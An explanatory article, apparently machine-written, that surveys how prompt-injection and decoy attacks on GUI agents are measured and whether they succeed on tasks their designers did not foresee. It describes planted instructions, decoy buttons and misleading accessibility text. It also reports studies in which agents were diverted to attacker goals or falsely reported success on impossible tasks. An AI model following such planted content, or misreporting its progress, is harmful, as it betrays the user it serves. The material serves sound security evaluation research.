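# Do attacks on GUI agents work on tasks they were not designed for? Known and unknown tasks in the measurement of adversarial content

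## GUI agents, adversarial content and the meanings of "known task"

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out a user's instruction by observing a graphical interface and clicking, typing or scrolling in it. It might set an alarm, book a flight or tidy an inbox, using the same screens a person would. People other than the user and the agent's developer supply much of what appears on those screens, such as product listings, posts, advertisements and messages from strangers. Adversarial content is text, an image or an interface element that someone places where the agent will observe it, to divert the agent from the user's task.

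Researchers have built many attacks of this sort, and they usually report a success rate, which depends on the tasks in the test. A decoy written for one request may work only on that request, or it may work on nearly any request. The difference matters in practice because an attacker can rarely foresee what a user will ask for.

### How the agent works

Nearly all GUI agents run the same loop. Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey of the field, write it as

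$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, $m_t$ is what it retains from earlier steps, and $a_t$ is the next action. The policy $\pi$ is the rule for choosing an action from those inputs, and $\sim$ means that the choice can involve chance, so two runs on the same screen may go differently. In current agents the policy is mostly a language model or a vision-language model, called the backbone model, and ordinary software around it takes the screenshots and performs the clicks.

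OpenAI's *Computer use* guide for developers describes how a commercial GUI agent works in five steps. The developer's program sends the task to the model, reads the list of actions the model returns, performs them in order, captures the new screen and sends it back, and repeats this until the model returns no more actions. Google documents much the same cycle for browsers, phones and desktops, with an optional scan of the screenshots for hidden instructions.

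Some GUI agents work from screenshots alone. Others read the DOM (the tree of elements a browser builds from a page's code) or the accessibility tree (the structured list of buttons and labels an operating system keeps for screen readers). Many combine screenshots with one of these trees. An attack can work only if it changes something the agent reads, so a doctored photograph has no effect on an agent that reads only text.

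The formula does not record who wrote the observation. The goal comes from the user, but $o_t$ mixes the application's own controls with whatever third parties have put on the screen, and the model receives all of it as one input. Developers cannot simply remove the untrusted third-party content because, as Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Secure-CUA*, legitimate tasks need some of it. For example, an agent has to read an email to summarise it.

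### How outsiders' content reaches the screen

The weakest attacker in this literature is a person with an ordinary account. *Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) assumes someone who can publish product descriptions, social media posts and personal messages but cannot touch the application's code, the operating system or the agent. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 142 risky tasks in 13 Android apps, sorts the carriers of adversarial content into five groups: messages sent directly to the user, web pages, posts in online communities, stored records (such as a PDF received as an attachment or a calendar entry created from a stranger's invitation), and data returned by outside software tools that the agent calls. The tool data does not pass through the screen.

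Images also work as adversarial content. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) describes tests that replace a single image on a page with an altered copy and leave the rest of the page unchanged. In *MIRAGE* (2026), the attacker is a merchant or advertiser who controls an advertising slot or a block of shop content.

A software developer is in a stronger position than someone who posts a comment. Besides messages and posts, *MobileProbe* (2026) covers a third-party app that an attacker has repackaged. The app can draw any elements inside its own window, which Android allows without extra permissions. Whoever builds the app also writes its accessibility text, which most users never see or hear. A developer controls every screen of the app and can at least guess what people do there, while someone who posts a comment controls only part of a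 page and doesn't know what task will bring an agent to it.

### What the rates count

Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The definition leaves two things open, namely how much of the attacker's wish the agent must carry out and which runs count as test cases. Chen and colleagues settle both explicitly. They count a run as a success for the attacker if the agent carries out the attack fully or in part, and they drop runs in which the agent never reached the planted content:

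$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{executed} + \text{partial}}{\text{all tasks} - \text{tasks where the agent never reached the content}}$$

With Gemini-3-Pro as the model, 12 of the 142 runs never reached the adversarial content. Of the other 130, the agent executed the attack in 76 and partly executed it in 11, a rate of 66.9%. MAI-UI-8B, a small model specialised for interfaces, failed to reach the content in 53 runs and fell for the attack in 36 of the remaining 89, or 40.4%. If Chen and colleagues had divided by all 142 tasks, the rates would have been 61.3% and 25.4%, and the small model would have looked a good deal safer only because it got lost more often. The same problem affects any comparison of familiar and unfamiliar tasks, since agents get lost more often on the unfamiliar ones.

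Misleading rate is a narrower measure, the share of test cases in which the agent takes a misleading action that the researchers defined in advance, such as clicking a decoy button. Liu and colleagues defined two such actions, clicking inside a marked region of the screen and ending the task early. A run counts as misled if the agent takes either action at any step. They planted only one piece of misleading content per task so that they could trace an error to its cause.

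A misled agent may still complete its task if it clicks the decoy, notices that nothing useful happened, and carries on. Across 13 combinations of agent and model, Liu and colleagues found an average misleading rate of 42.0%, while the average success rate on the user's own tasks fell by 13.6 percentage points, from 30.8% to 17.2%. AutoDroid, a text-based agent, running on GPT-4o-mini was misled in 32.4% of runs, yet its success rate rose from 5.3% without an attack to 7.4% under attack, which Liu and colleagues attribute to chance. A fall in task success is therefore a poor substitute for directly counting how often agents are misled, especially with weak agents, which have little success to lose.

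The unit of counting also varies. *AdvAgent* (2024), an early attack on web agents, measures success per step. *LoginTrap* (2026) uses two measures per task and adds one per web page, because an agent may behave differently on the same page depending on the harmless task it was given. Rates per step, per task and per page are not comparable, even when all three are called attack success.

### Known to whom?

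Writers call a task "known" or "seen" in at least three senses, and they do not always say which they mean.

A task can be known to the attacker. Design tasks are those on which the attacker wrote, selected or optimised the adversarial content. Held-out tasks are used only to test it. The generalisation gap is attack success on the design tasks minus attack success on the held-out tasks, with everything else equal. This is the quantity to use when judging how well an attack would work on requests the attacker never saw.

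A task can also be known to the agent, because the developer trained or tuned the model on that task or a similar one. Outsiders can seldom check this, since the makers of commercial models do not publish full lists of their training data, and a model may have been trained on thousands of walkthroughs for a popular app without anyone intending it.

Finally, the application may or may not support the task. An unsupported task is one the application cannot carry out, such as sending money from a note-taking app. *When Agents See Differently* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and uses the labels "known tasks" and "unknown tasks" only for this distinction.

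A task can easily be known in one sense but not in another. Suppose an attacker has planted a decoy in a note-taking app, and tested it on two requests while designing it: making a note and exporting a note as a PDF. The agent's developer, who doesn't know about the decoy, has tuned the agent on recordings of people making and deleting notes in the same app and sending money in a banking app. The note-taking app can make, delete and export notes, but it cannot send money.

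| The user's request | Did the attacker design on it? | Did the agent train on it? | Does the app support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a note called "Groceries" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the note called "Groceries" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Export the note as a PDF | Yes | No | Yes |
| Send Anna 20 euros | No | Yes, in another app | No |

Now suppose that the decoy catches the agent more often when the user wants a new note than when the user wants to send money. It would be tempting to conclude that the attack generalises badly. But the two requests differ in two ways at once: the attacker had not prepared for the transfer, and the app could not perform it. The agent's training differs a little too, since it learned about transfers elsewhere. Making a note against deleting one is the cleaner comparison for the attacker's knowledge, because the agent has practised both and the app supports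 both. Making a note against exporting one isolates the agent's training instead. (With one request of each sort, of course, the comparison would be worthless for other reasons. Each row stands for a whole set of tasks.)

For a detector that learns to spot attacks from examples, "known task" can also mean a task in its training data. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tests detectors both on new tasks from applications in their training data and on applications outside it. Cross-model transfer is the separate question of whether an attack designed against one backbone model works on another, and it can be high or low even when the tasks stay the same.

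### A ladder of novelty

Even when it is clear whose knowledge is meant, an unknown task may be similar to the known ones or very different from them. It helps to rank unknown tasks by how different they are.

The smallest change from the task an attack was designed for is a reworded instruction. "Start a shopping list for me" may mean the same thing as "make a note called Groceries", and the correct clicks do not change. The next level is a new goal in the same app, such as deleting a note instead of making one. The agent passes through many of the same screens but has to do something else on them. A new app of the same kind is a larger change: the goal is still to make a note, but the layout, labels and order of steps are different. A new domain, such as booking a hotel room, makes both the goal and the interface unfamiliar. An unsupported request is the largest change, though it arguably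 belongs in a separate category.

How unfamiliar a task can be and still be a meaningful test of an attack depends on where the attack's content is placed. If a developer builds a decoy into one app, agents will encounter it under reworded instructions, new goals and unsupported requests, but not in a new app unless the attacker moves it there. An advertisement or a post can appear on many sites, so new apps and new domains are fair tests of it.

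Recent work on agents that are not under attack shows that a new app changes the task for the agent, even when the goal stays the same. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 task templates and ran them across 52 Android apps, holding the instruction, the starting state and the condition for success constant. The 11 agents that worked from the instruction alone succeeded on 38.7% of tasks in the apps of AndroidWorld, a widely used benchmark, and on 27.3% in other apps of the same category. The better agents tended to lose the most; Gemini-3.1-Pro dropped 29 points on the templates taken from AndroidWorld. Some of the drop could reflect harder apps, since Tran and colleagues checked that a person could finish every task but not that the apps were equally easy.

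An unsupported request asks for something the app cannot do, so no sequence of clicks in the app would satisfy the user. At every other level, a correct sequence exists and the adversarial content competes with it. When the app lacks the function, the agent should stop and report this or look for another app, but not every agent can tell that the function is missing. *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026) includes tasks that test this skill, such as finding out whether Markor, an Android note-taking app, can create a LaTeX file. A high attack success rate on unsupported requests may therefore reflect the lack of a correct route through the app, and should not be read as the far end of a scale that starts with rewording.

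### Where the splits came from

The ladder predates the attacks and comes from tests of agents' ability, which were used to measure whether an agent had learned to use the web in general or only certain websites.

In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) collected 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, trained models on 1,009 of the tasks and divided the rest into three test sets. The cross-domain set contains tasks from two whole areas of the web, information and services, which they excluded from training. The cross-website set contains tasks from individual sites they excluded, though other sites in the same areas did appear in training. The cross-task set is a random fifth of the remaining tasks, so the training data included pages from the same sites and, as they acknowledge, probably similar tasks.

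*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for phones. Its dataset, AndroidControl, has 15,283 recorded demonstrations in 833 apps. The test data include a random sample as well as sets with unseen tasks, unseen apps and unseen app categories.

| Test set | What was missing from training | Size | Steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, cross-task | The particular task | 252 tasks | 52.0% |
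| Mind2Web, cross-website | The website | 177 tasks | 38.9% |
| Mind2Web, cross-domain | The whole domain | 912 tasks | 39.6% |
| AndroidControl, in-domain | Nothing by design | 721 demonstrations | 70.8% |
| AndroidControl, task-unseen | The task | 803 demonstrations | 59.6% |
| AndroidControl, app-unseen | The app | 631 demonstrations | 58.5% |
| AndroidControl, category-unseen | The category of app | 700 demonstrations | 57.4% |

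The Mind2Web figures are for the best model in the study, and a step counts as correct only if the model picks both the right element and the right operation. The AndroidControl figures are for PaLM 2S, a Google language model, after its heaviest fine-tuning and given only the overall goal, without step-by-step directions. These figures are out of date as measures of ability. No model in the Mind2Web study completed more than 7.1% of whole tasks in any of the three test sets, whereas Tran and colleagues refer to recent systems that score above 90% on live Android benchmarks.

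The pattern is more durable than the numbers. In both datasets, performance falls by 11 to 13 points when the test moves to unfamiliar material, but hardly falls further as the material becomes less familiar. Deng and colleagues found that a new domain was no harder than a new website, and concluded that the difficulty came from the variety of site designs rather than the subject matter. This fits what Tran and colleagues found three years later. In AndroidControl, performance is similar across the unseen sets partly because they share demonstrations. The paper describes the category-unseen demonstrations as also belonging to the other two sets, but this cannot be true of every one, because there are 700 of them and only 631 demonstrations in the app-unseen set.

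AndroidControl also shows that the gap depends on how much the model is trained, not only on the tasks. After fine-tuning on five demonstrations, the model got 26.9% of steps right in domain and between 25.1% and 26.4% on the unseen sets, which is almost no gap. With more training, the gap widened because accuracy rose on every set but rose faster on material like the training data.

A test set described as new can also contain tasks similar to those in training. *AdaptAgent* (2024) reports that Mind2Web's cross-task set overlaps substantially with the training tasks, which may inflate scores, and replaces it with the tasks least similar to any others on the same site. If that is right, the 52.0% in the table partly measures performance on familiar tasks. Other tasks held out at random may not be unseen either.

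Both datasets remain in use. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026) evaluates on Mind2Web's three settings, and *SE-GA* (2026) evaluates on AndroidControl's out-of-domain data.

Attack researchers first adopted Mind2Web's tasks and later the idea of the split. *AdvAgent* uses its websites and step-by-step scoring, and *LoginTrap* follows its five top-level domains. *MIRAGE* uses 163 of its tasks, chosen so that each of the 137 websites appears at least once. This coverage does not make it a test on unknown tasks, because a language model wrote the attacker's aim for each case after receiving both the screenshot and the user's request. Good results across the 137 websites therefore show that attacks can be built for many different sites, but not whether an attack built for one site would work on another.

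To find out whether an attack works on tasks it was not designed for, the researcher has to withhold tasks from the attacker, not from the agent. *Learning to Inject* (2026) does this for agents that call software tools instead of operating a screen. It develops attack strings on a few pairs of user task and attacker goal, then tests them on other pairs. Some of these come from entirely different applications, so that strings developed on banking tasks are tested on travel or workplace tasks.

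## Reasons to expect a difference, and what each predicts

There are at least four reasons an attack's success might differ between design tasks and held-out tasks, and one reason it might not. These reasons concern different stages of an attack, so this section describes the stages first.

### Four stages of an attack

For an attack to succeed, the agent must reach the adversarial content, take it in, act on it and complete what the attacker wanted. Each stage requires the one before it, so the chance of success is a product:

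$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{reach}) \times P(\text{take in}\mid\text{reach}) \times P(\text{act}\mid\text{take in}) \times P(\text{complete}\mid\text{act})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Published rates often cover only part of the product. A misleading rate includes only the first three factors, while the success rate that Chen and colleagues use for their Android benchmark leaves out the first.

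Changing the task can change any of the four. The chance of reaching the content depends on the agent's route. *MobileProbe* raises this as a problem for comparing agents, since two agents given the same task may take different paths past content planted at a fixed step. A single agent will also take different paths when its task changes.

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, shows how much this can matter, using agents that call software tools instead of operating a screen. The study planted an instruction in the output of the first, second or third tool that a task called for, with 20 scenarios at each position. Success against GPT-4o-mini fell from 60% to 20% to 10%. With the instruction in the first tool's output, 18 of the 20 runs met it and 12 followed it. With the second tool, only 7 runs met it, because the agent had usually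 finished by then, and 4 followed it. Among runs that met the instruction, then, success fell only from 67% to 57%, and most of the drop came from reach. (With the third tool 7 runs met it and 2 followed it, which is too few to say whether the agent had also become more resistant.)

An agent can also see content without using it for the task. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on web agents, includes a task in which the user wants a comment on a software issue saying that "we are working on it". *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that the agent can post this comment without reading the issue description, which contains the adversarial content. The later paper therefore changes the task so that the agent must choose between two comments, depending on whether the description mentions critical data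 loss. The agent now has to read the description, so the second factor should rise even though the adversarial content is in the same place.

This second factor is the hardest to observe. Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Not an A11y*, come close to observing it by reading the full logs of Android agents. They record "context drift" when an agent works an injected instruction into its reasoning, memory or plan, but not when it only quotes or summarises the instruction. This test is stricter than checking whether the agent took the content in, since an agent can read an instruction carefully and reject it.

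Whether the agent acts on the content depends on how well it suits the user's request and on what else the agent could do. The distance from the current page to the attacker's goal partly determines whether the agent completes that goal. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) notes that an agent may appear to resist an instruction only because following it is too much work, and varies the work by placing the goal on the current page, one navigation away, or several navigations away. A new task can change that distance if the agent meets the same content on a different page.

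### Starting and finishing in WASP

WASP measures the last stages separately. It runs on working copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and Reddit, a discussion forum. The attacker can write issues, posts and comments but cannot alter the sites themselves. Evtimov and colleagues combined 21 attacker goals with two easy user requests per site and two forms of adversarial content, making 84 test cases. The attacker goals include deleting a project and changing the user's email address.

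They scored every run twice, for what they call intermediate success and end-to-end success. For intermediate success, a language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the content had diverted the agent from the user's goal. For end-to-end success, a fixed rule checked whether the site's final state met the attacker's goal. The counts below are calculated from their published rates, and the last column assumes that the judge marked every completed attack as a diversion.

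| Agent | Diverted | Goal completed | Completed, as a share of diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, instructions in system message | 72 of 84 (85.7%) | 14 (16.7%) | 19% |
| OpenAI o1, instructions in developer message | 49 (58.3%) | 13 (15.5%) | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 49 (58.3%) | 5 (6.0%) | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 45 (53.6%) | 3 (3.6%) | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, page supplied as tool output | 45 (53.6%) | 0 | 0% |
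| GPT-4o, text and labelled screenshot | 36 (42.9%) | 3 (3.6%) | 8% |

The two o1 rows differ only in which of two slots held the developer's standing instructions. Moving the instructions cut diverted runs by a third but completed attacks by only one. A study would therefore find a large effect if it reported only diversion, and almost none if it reported only completion.

Two forms of content can rank differently depending on whether the measure is how often they divert the agent or how often they achieve the attacker's goal. When the goal was contained in a link address, the content diverted Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 81.0% of cases but never achieved the goal. When the goal was written openly, the content diverted the agent in only 26.2% of cases but achieved the goal in 7.1%. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that an agent working from screenshots may not see all of a long address, and so follow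 the link without learning what to do next.

Evtimov and colleagues also traced GPT-4o's runs by hand for one user request. In nearly half of them, the agent's first action after encountering the content served the attacker. Some of these agents later returned to the user's task, and others clicked on unrelated things while their reasoning still aimed at the attacker's goal. In one run, the agent opened the account settings as the attacker had instructed, then lost track of that instruction. It went back to the user's request to comment on an issue but no longer knew which issue, so it completed neither task. The researchers call this "security through incompetence" and warn that it will fade as agents improve.

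For some newer models, the main obstacle now comes earlier, in getting the agent to engage with planted content at all. *ANGLER* (2026), another benchmark for web agents, separates engagement with that content from completion of the attacker's goal. With GPT-4o, pop-ups led to engagement in 83.3% of cases and completion in 42.3%. Across four attacks that alter the agent's surroundings, engagement was at most 5.4% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 2.3% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. With these models, a low success rate for pop-ups mostly means that the agent ignored them. Neither model is safe in general, since what the benchmark classes as direct prompt injection still succeeded against them about a third of the time. *ceLLMate* (2025), which tests a defence for browser agents, had already judged WASP's fixed attacks too weak for newer models and replaced them with scripts that carry out the attacker's goals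 directly.

The success rates for an attack's stages can be multiplied together only when they all refer to the same runs, and published rates do not always meet this condition. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) measures diversion to the attacker's page, engagement with it, and compromise. It averages the first two only over attacks that use such a page, but averages compromise over all attacks, including direct downloads, so the compromise rate can exceed the diversion rate.

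### Selection on the design tasks

An attacker who tries many versions of an attack and keeps the best will see its success rate drop on new tasks, even if the new tasks are no different. Suppose the attacker writes 20 wordings, tests each on 10 tasks, and keeps the one with the most successes. Every wording has a true success rate of 40% on every task, and all outcomes are independent.

A single wording's score follows the binomial distribution. Write $F(k)$ for the chance that it succeeds on at most $k$ of the 10 tasks. The best of the 20 scores at most $k$ only if all 20 do, which has probability $F(k)^{20}$. The expected best score is the sum, over $k$ from 0 to 9, of the chance that the best score exceeds $k$:

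$$E[\text{best}] = \sum_{k=0}^{9}\left(1 - F(k)^{20}\right)$$

| $k$ | One wording scores at most $k$ | All 20 score at most $k$ | At least one scores more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | below 0.168 | 0.000 | 1.000 each |
| 3 | 0.382 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.633 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.834 | 0.026 | 0.974 |
| 6 | 0.945 | 0.324 | 0.676 |
| 7 | 0.988 | 0.781 | 0.219 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.033 |
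| 9 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The last column adds up to 6.90, so the winning wording scores about 69% on the design tasks on average. On fresh tasks it scores 40%, like all the others. The generalisation gap of 29 percentage points is entirely due to luck.

A shortcut gives nearly the same answer and shows what the gap depends on. For a true rate $p$, $n$ design tasks and $m$ wordings,

$$E[\text{best rate}] \approx p + \kappa_m\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

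where $\kappa_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.87 for 20 draws. With 10 tasks this gives 0.40 + 1.87 × 0.155 = 0.69. With 100 tasks it gives 0.49, and the gap shrinks to 9 points. Trying only 5 wordings on 10 tasks would produce a best score of about 58%.

Real wordings differ in quality, so selection also finds a better attack. If the true rates vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same approximation gives the selected wording a rate of about 74% on the 10 design tasks and about 50% on new ones. The search has then improved the attack by about 10 points, although the gain measured on the design tasks is about 34.

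Smith and Winkler (2006), writing about business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect one of its names. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in a setting close to attack design, where language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored best. After repeated selection, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Hu and Tang also account for all candidates facing the same items, which the calculation above leaves out. An easy batch raises every score together and gives no candidate an advantage, so near-copies of one wording produce a smaller gap than independent wordings do.

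Recognising selection requires testing the losing wordings too. If selection is the whole explanation, the winning wording's success rate drops on held-out tasks while the average over all 20 wordings stays the same. The drop should also shrink as the number of design tasks grows, and it should be equally large whether or not the held-out tasks closely resemble the design tasks.

### Loss of fit between the lure and the user's goal

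A lure often works by looking like a step towards what the user wants. If the user wants something else, the agent has less reason to take that step. This lowers the third factor and may also lower the second, because an agent may ignore text unrelated to its task.

Evtimov and colleagues tested this by removing the user's request from the adversarial content, so that it referred only to "your task". Both models had a system prompt warning them about such attacks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was diverted in 50.0% of cases when the content named the request and in 32.1% when it did not. For GPT-4o, the rates were 22.6% and 7.1%. Completed attacks were too rare to compare. The results show how much less often adversarial content diverts these models when it is not written for a particular request. Content that names a different request from the user's might be even less effective, but WASP does not test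 that.

*Context manipulation attacks* (2025) reports a similar dependence for attacks that corrupt a web agent's stored plan, which don't have to reach the agent through a page. On tasks that asked for an opinion, planted plans aligned with the user's task succeeded 94.7% of the time and directly inserted ones 70.7%. On factual tasks, the rates were 18.7% and 0%. Aligning the plan with the user's task raised the success rate on both kinds of task, but the kind of task made a larger difference.

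Loss of fit predicts a gradual decline in attack success. A reworded request should reduce success slightly, and a new goal in the same app should reduce it more. Unlike selection, loss of fit should affect the rejected wordings as well as the selected one, provided they too were written around the design tasks. The most direct check is to edit the lure to mention the new request, without any further search. If success then recovers, loss of fit caused the decline. A generic lure should succeed less often on the design tasks but decline less on new ones.

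### No legitimate alternative

When an app cannot do what the user asks, the decoy no longer competes with a correct button. Suppose an agent chooses each option in proportion to how promising it looks, with a weight of 1 for the decoy, 3 for the correct button and 1 for stopping. The agent picks the decoy 20% of the time. Without the correct button, it picks the same decoy 50% of the time.

An agent given an impossible task should end it instead of substituting another action, according to *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026), but agents often carry on. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 that was asked for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago. It sorted the results by date and kept scrolling. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of hallucination in agents, found that agents with impossible goals may invent interface elements, fill in the wrong fields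 or report success too early, even though they could have reported the problem. An agent in that state is looking for any apparent way to continue, and a decoy can provide one.

This explanation predicts that attacks succeed more often on unsupported requests than on supported ones, the opposite of what loss of fit predicts. A researcher could test it by giving an agent the same request and decoy in two versions of an app, one with the requested function and one without. The attack should succeed more often where the function is missing. The effect should be weaker in agents that recognise an impossible request, and could reverse in an agent that stops before it meets the decoy.

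### The agent's own skill

Practice on a task may make an agent easier or harder to attack on that task. A skilled agent is more likely to reach the screens that contain the adversarial content and to complete whatever it starts, including the attacker's goal, so skill tends to raise the first and last factors. Skill also tends to lower the third, because an agent that already knows the right button has less need of advice from the screen.

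Comparisons between agents give some support to the first half of this. In the Android benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the fewer runs in which an agent failed to reach the content, the more often it fell for the attack when it did reach it. This pattern holds almost perfectly across the six agents. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, for example, failed to reach the content in 36 runs and had an attack success rate of 44.3%, between the extremes of Gemini-3-Pro and MAI-UI-8B. The rate excludes runs that never reached the content, so reach alone cannot explain the pattern. However, the agents differ in more than skill, and comparing them does not show that a single agent is more vulnerable on the tasks it knows best.

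If the agent's skill causes the gap, the gap should depend on the agent's training and not the attacker's. Training the agent on half of the held-out tasks should then change how well the attack works on that half, even if the attacker is not retrained. If skill matters mainly because it helps the agent complete the attacker's goal, attacks should succeed more often on familiar tasks when that goal takes several steps, and the difference should mostly disappear when a single click counts as success.

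### Structure that all tasks in an app share

The remaining explanation predicts little difference between known and unknown tasks. Li and colleagues argue that requests that sound different often require the same operations. In a journaling app, most tasks involve creating, finding, editing or deleting an entry. Whatever the request, the agent has to judge what state the app is in, find a route and choose a control. Adversarial content that interferes with one of these common judgements does not need to be tailored to the request. For instance, a false notice that the app is not ready for use is as relevant to deleting an entry as to creating one.

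On this view, attacks should succeed about as often on new tasks as on known ones if the new tasks pass through the shared step, however unfamiliar their wording. They should succeed less often on tasks that bypass it, such as one that begins from a notification and opens an entry directly. Content aimed at a single operation, like exporting a file, should generalise less well than content aimed at the state of the whole app. Unsupported requests should make little difference as long as the agent opens the app and makes the same initial judgement.

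Equal success rates are still weak evidence for shared structure, because the other mechanisms can offset each other. Suppose that on familiar tasks an agent reaches the content 90% of the time, takes it in 80% of the time, acts on it 50% of the time and completes the attacker's goal 50% of the time. The attack succeeds in 18% of runs. On unfamiliar tasks the agent gets lost more often, so it reaches the content only 60% of the time, but it is also less confident and acts on the content 75% of the time. If the other two rates are unchanged, the attack again succeeds in 18% of runs. Shared structure would also keep the rate at each stage roughly equal, so a researcher can tell the two cases apart by recording the stage at which each run ended.

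## Fixed content in an app, tested on new instructions

Li and colleagues argue in *When Agents See Differently* that different requests in one app share the same early decisions. They built adversarial content into Android apps, left it unchanged, and gave agents instructions they had not used to design it. They released the paper in September 2026 and revised it in November, and the figures here come from the revision.

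### The attack and its tasks

The attacker in this study publishes an altered copy of an open-source app. The copy has a decoy button and text that steers agents towards it, and people are unlikely to notice either. The attacker designs both before release, without seeing any user's instructions or knowing whether an agent will use the app. Clicking the decoy does nothing harmful, so the study measures how often agents are misled.

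The 13 apps come from *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 116 tasks for 20 Android apps, with 1 to 17 tasks per app. That is too few to test an attack on each app separately, so Li and colleagues expanded the task set for their 13 apps about sevenfold, to 546 tasks of four kinds.

| Kind of task | How the researchers obtained it | Share used to design the attack |
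|---|---|---|
| Original | Taken from AndroidWorld | 40% |
| Reworded | A language model rewrote existing instructions in other styles, such as a polite request or a blunt command | 40% |
| New in-app | A coding agent read the app's source code and documentation and wrote further tasks the app supports | 40% |
| Out-of-app | A coding agent wrote tasks the app cannot do, such as sending a text message from a note-taking app | None |

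The other 60% of the first three kinds, and all the out-of-app tasks, were used only for testing. No test instruction appeared word for word among the design tasks. This is a weak guarantee for the reworded tasks, because a rewording keeps the goal of the original, and the attacker may have designed the attack on another wording of the same goal.

The name "new in-app" can also mislead. These tasks are new relative to AndroidWorld, but the attacker used 40% of them to design the attack, as with the original tasks. The attacker had a sample of all three supported kinds, so a difference in misleading rate between them does not measure how well the attack generalizes beyond what the attacker knew. The difference could come from the tasks themselves or from the agents' familiarity with the AndroidWorld tasks, which have been public since 2024 and may be in training data.

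The search for adversarial content ran separately for each app and each pairing of agent and backbone model. It tried nine kinds of content on a few design tasks, chose one based on the results, and refined it on the design tasks. The content then stayed the same whatever the user asked.

Li and colleagues tested five agent frameworks, the software that feeds screens to a model and carries out its choices. DroidBot-GPT, AutoDroid and T3A give the model a text description of the screen, AppAgent gives it a screenshot with numbered elements, and M3A gives it both text and screenshots. They paired the frameworks with three backbone models: Qwen3.5-Flash, GPT-4o and Gemma 4 E4B IT, which is small enough to run on a phone. The results cover 14 of the 15 pairings, leaving out AppAgent with Gemma because it completed too few ordinary tasks for its misleading rate to be meaningful.

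### Two ways of scoring a click

In the static test, the researchers inserted the content into the text or image that the agent received and counted only the agent's first action. In the dynamic test, they built the content into a working app, installed it on a phone or an emulator, and checked whether the agent clicked the decoy within five steps. They reset the app's data before every dynamic run so that the app always started in the same state.

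In both tests, each task had three runs and counted as misled if the agent fell for the decoy in at least two of them. There is good reason to repeat runs. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, found that two runs of the same test agreed in only 65% to 94% of cases when a tool-calling agent reasoned before acting. But the two-out-of-three rule also changes the size of the differences it reports. If the decoy catches the agent with probability $p$ in each run, independently, the task counts as misled with probability

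$$P(\text{at least 2 of 3}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = p^2(3-2p)$$

A rate of 60% per run becomes 64.8% per task, and 70% becomes 78.4%, so a difference of 10 points grows to almost 14. The rule lowers rates that are already below 50%, so 40% becomes 35.2%. The rule has no effect when an agent does the same thing every time it meets a task. Real agents fall somewhere between these cases, so Li and colleagues' rates are hard to compare with those of studies that run each task once.

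### Four kinds of task and two labels

The average rates across the 14 pairings were as follows.

| Kind of task | Static misleading rate | Dynamic misleading rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.4% | 71.2% |
| Reworded | 77.9% | 67.4% |
| New in-app | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Out-of-app | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Across all four kinds, the static rate was 77.4% and the dynamic rate 67.2%. (These figures are from the study's abstract and match the average of its detailed results, but its discussion gives 77.9% and 66.9%.) Li and colleagues conclude from the similar rates that the content exploits weaknesses common to all tasks and does not depend on particular instructions.

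For some of their analyses, they merge the first three kinds of task into "known tasks", reasoning that an attacker can obtain or infer these goals from what the app does. They call the out-of-app tasks "unknown tasks". With each kind weighted equally, the dynamic rate is 67.0% on known tasks and 67.7% on unknown ones. From these two figures alone, it seems to make almost no difference whether the attacker could have foreseen the task.

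The four separate rates show a less consistent pattern. The dynamic rate falls by 8.8 points from original tasks to new in-app tasks, then rises by 5.3 points on out-of-app tasks. Because "unknown" here means unsupported, the two-way comparison cannot show whether an attack weakens on goals the attacker did not foresee. The lack of a correct route may raise the rate while the unfamiliar goal lowers it.

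The fall of 8.8 points is also hard to interpret because the kinds of task may contain different mixtures of apps. AndroidWorld has 17 tasks for a calendar app and only one for a drawing app. Suppose that a decoy works on 90% of requests in the calendar app and 50% in the drawing app. With 17 calendar tasks and one drawing task, the average is 88%. With ten tasks from each app, it is 70%, although the decoy works as well as before in both. Rates for each app and each kind of task would show whether a difference in the mixture of apps contributed to the fall.

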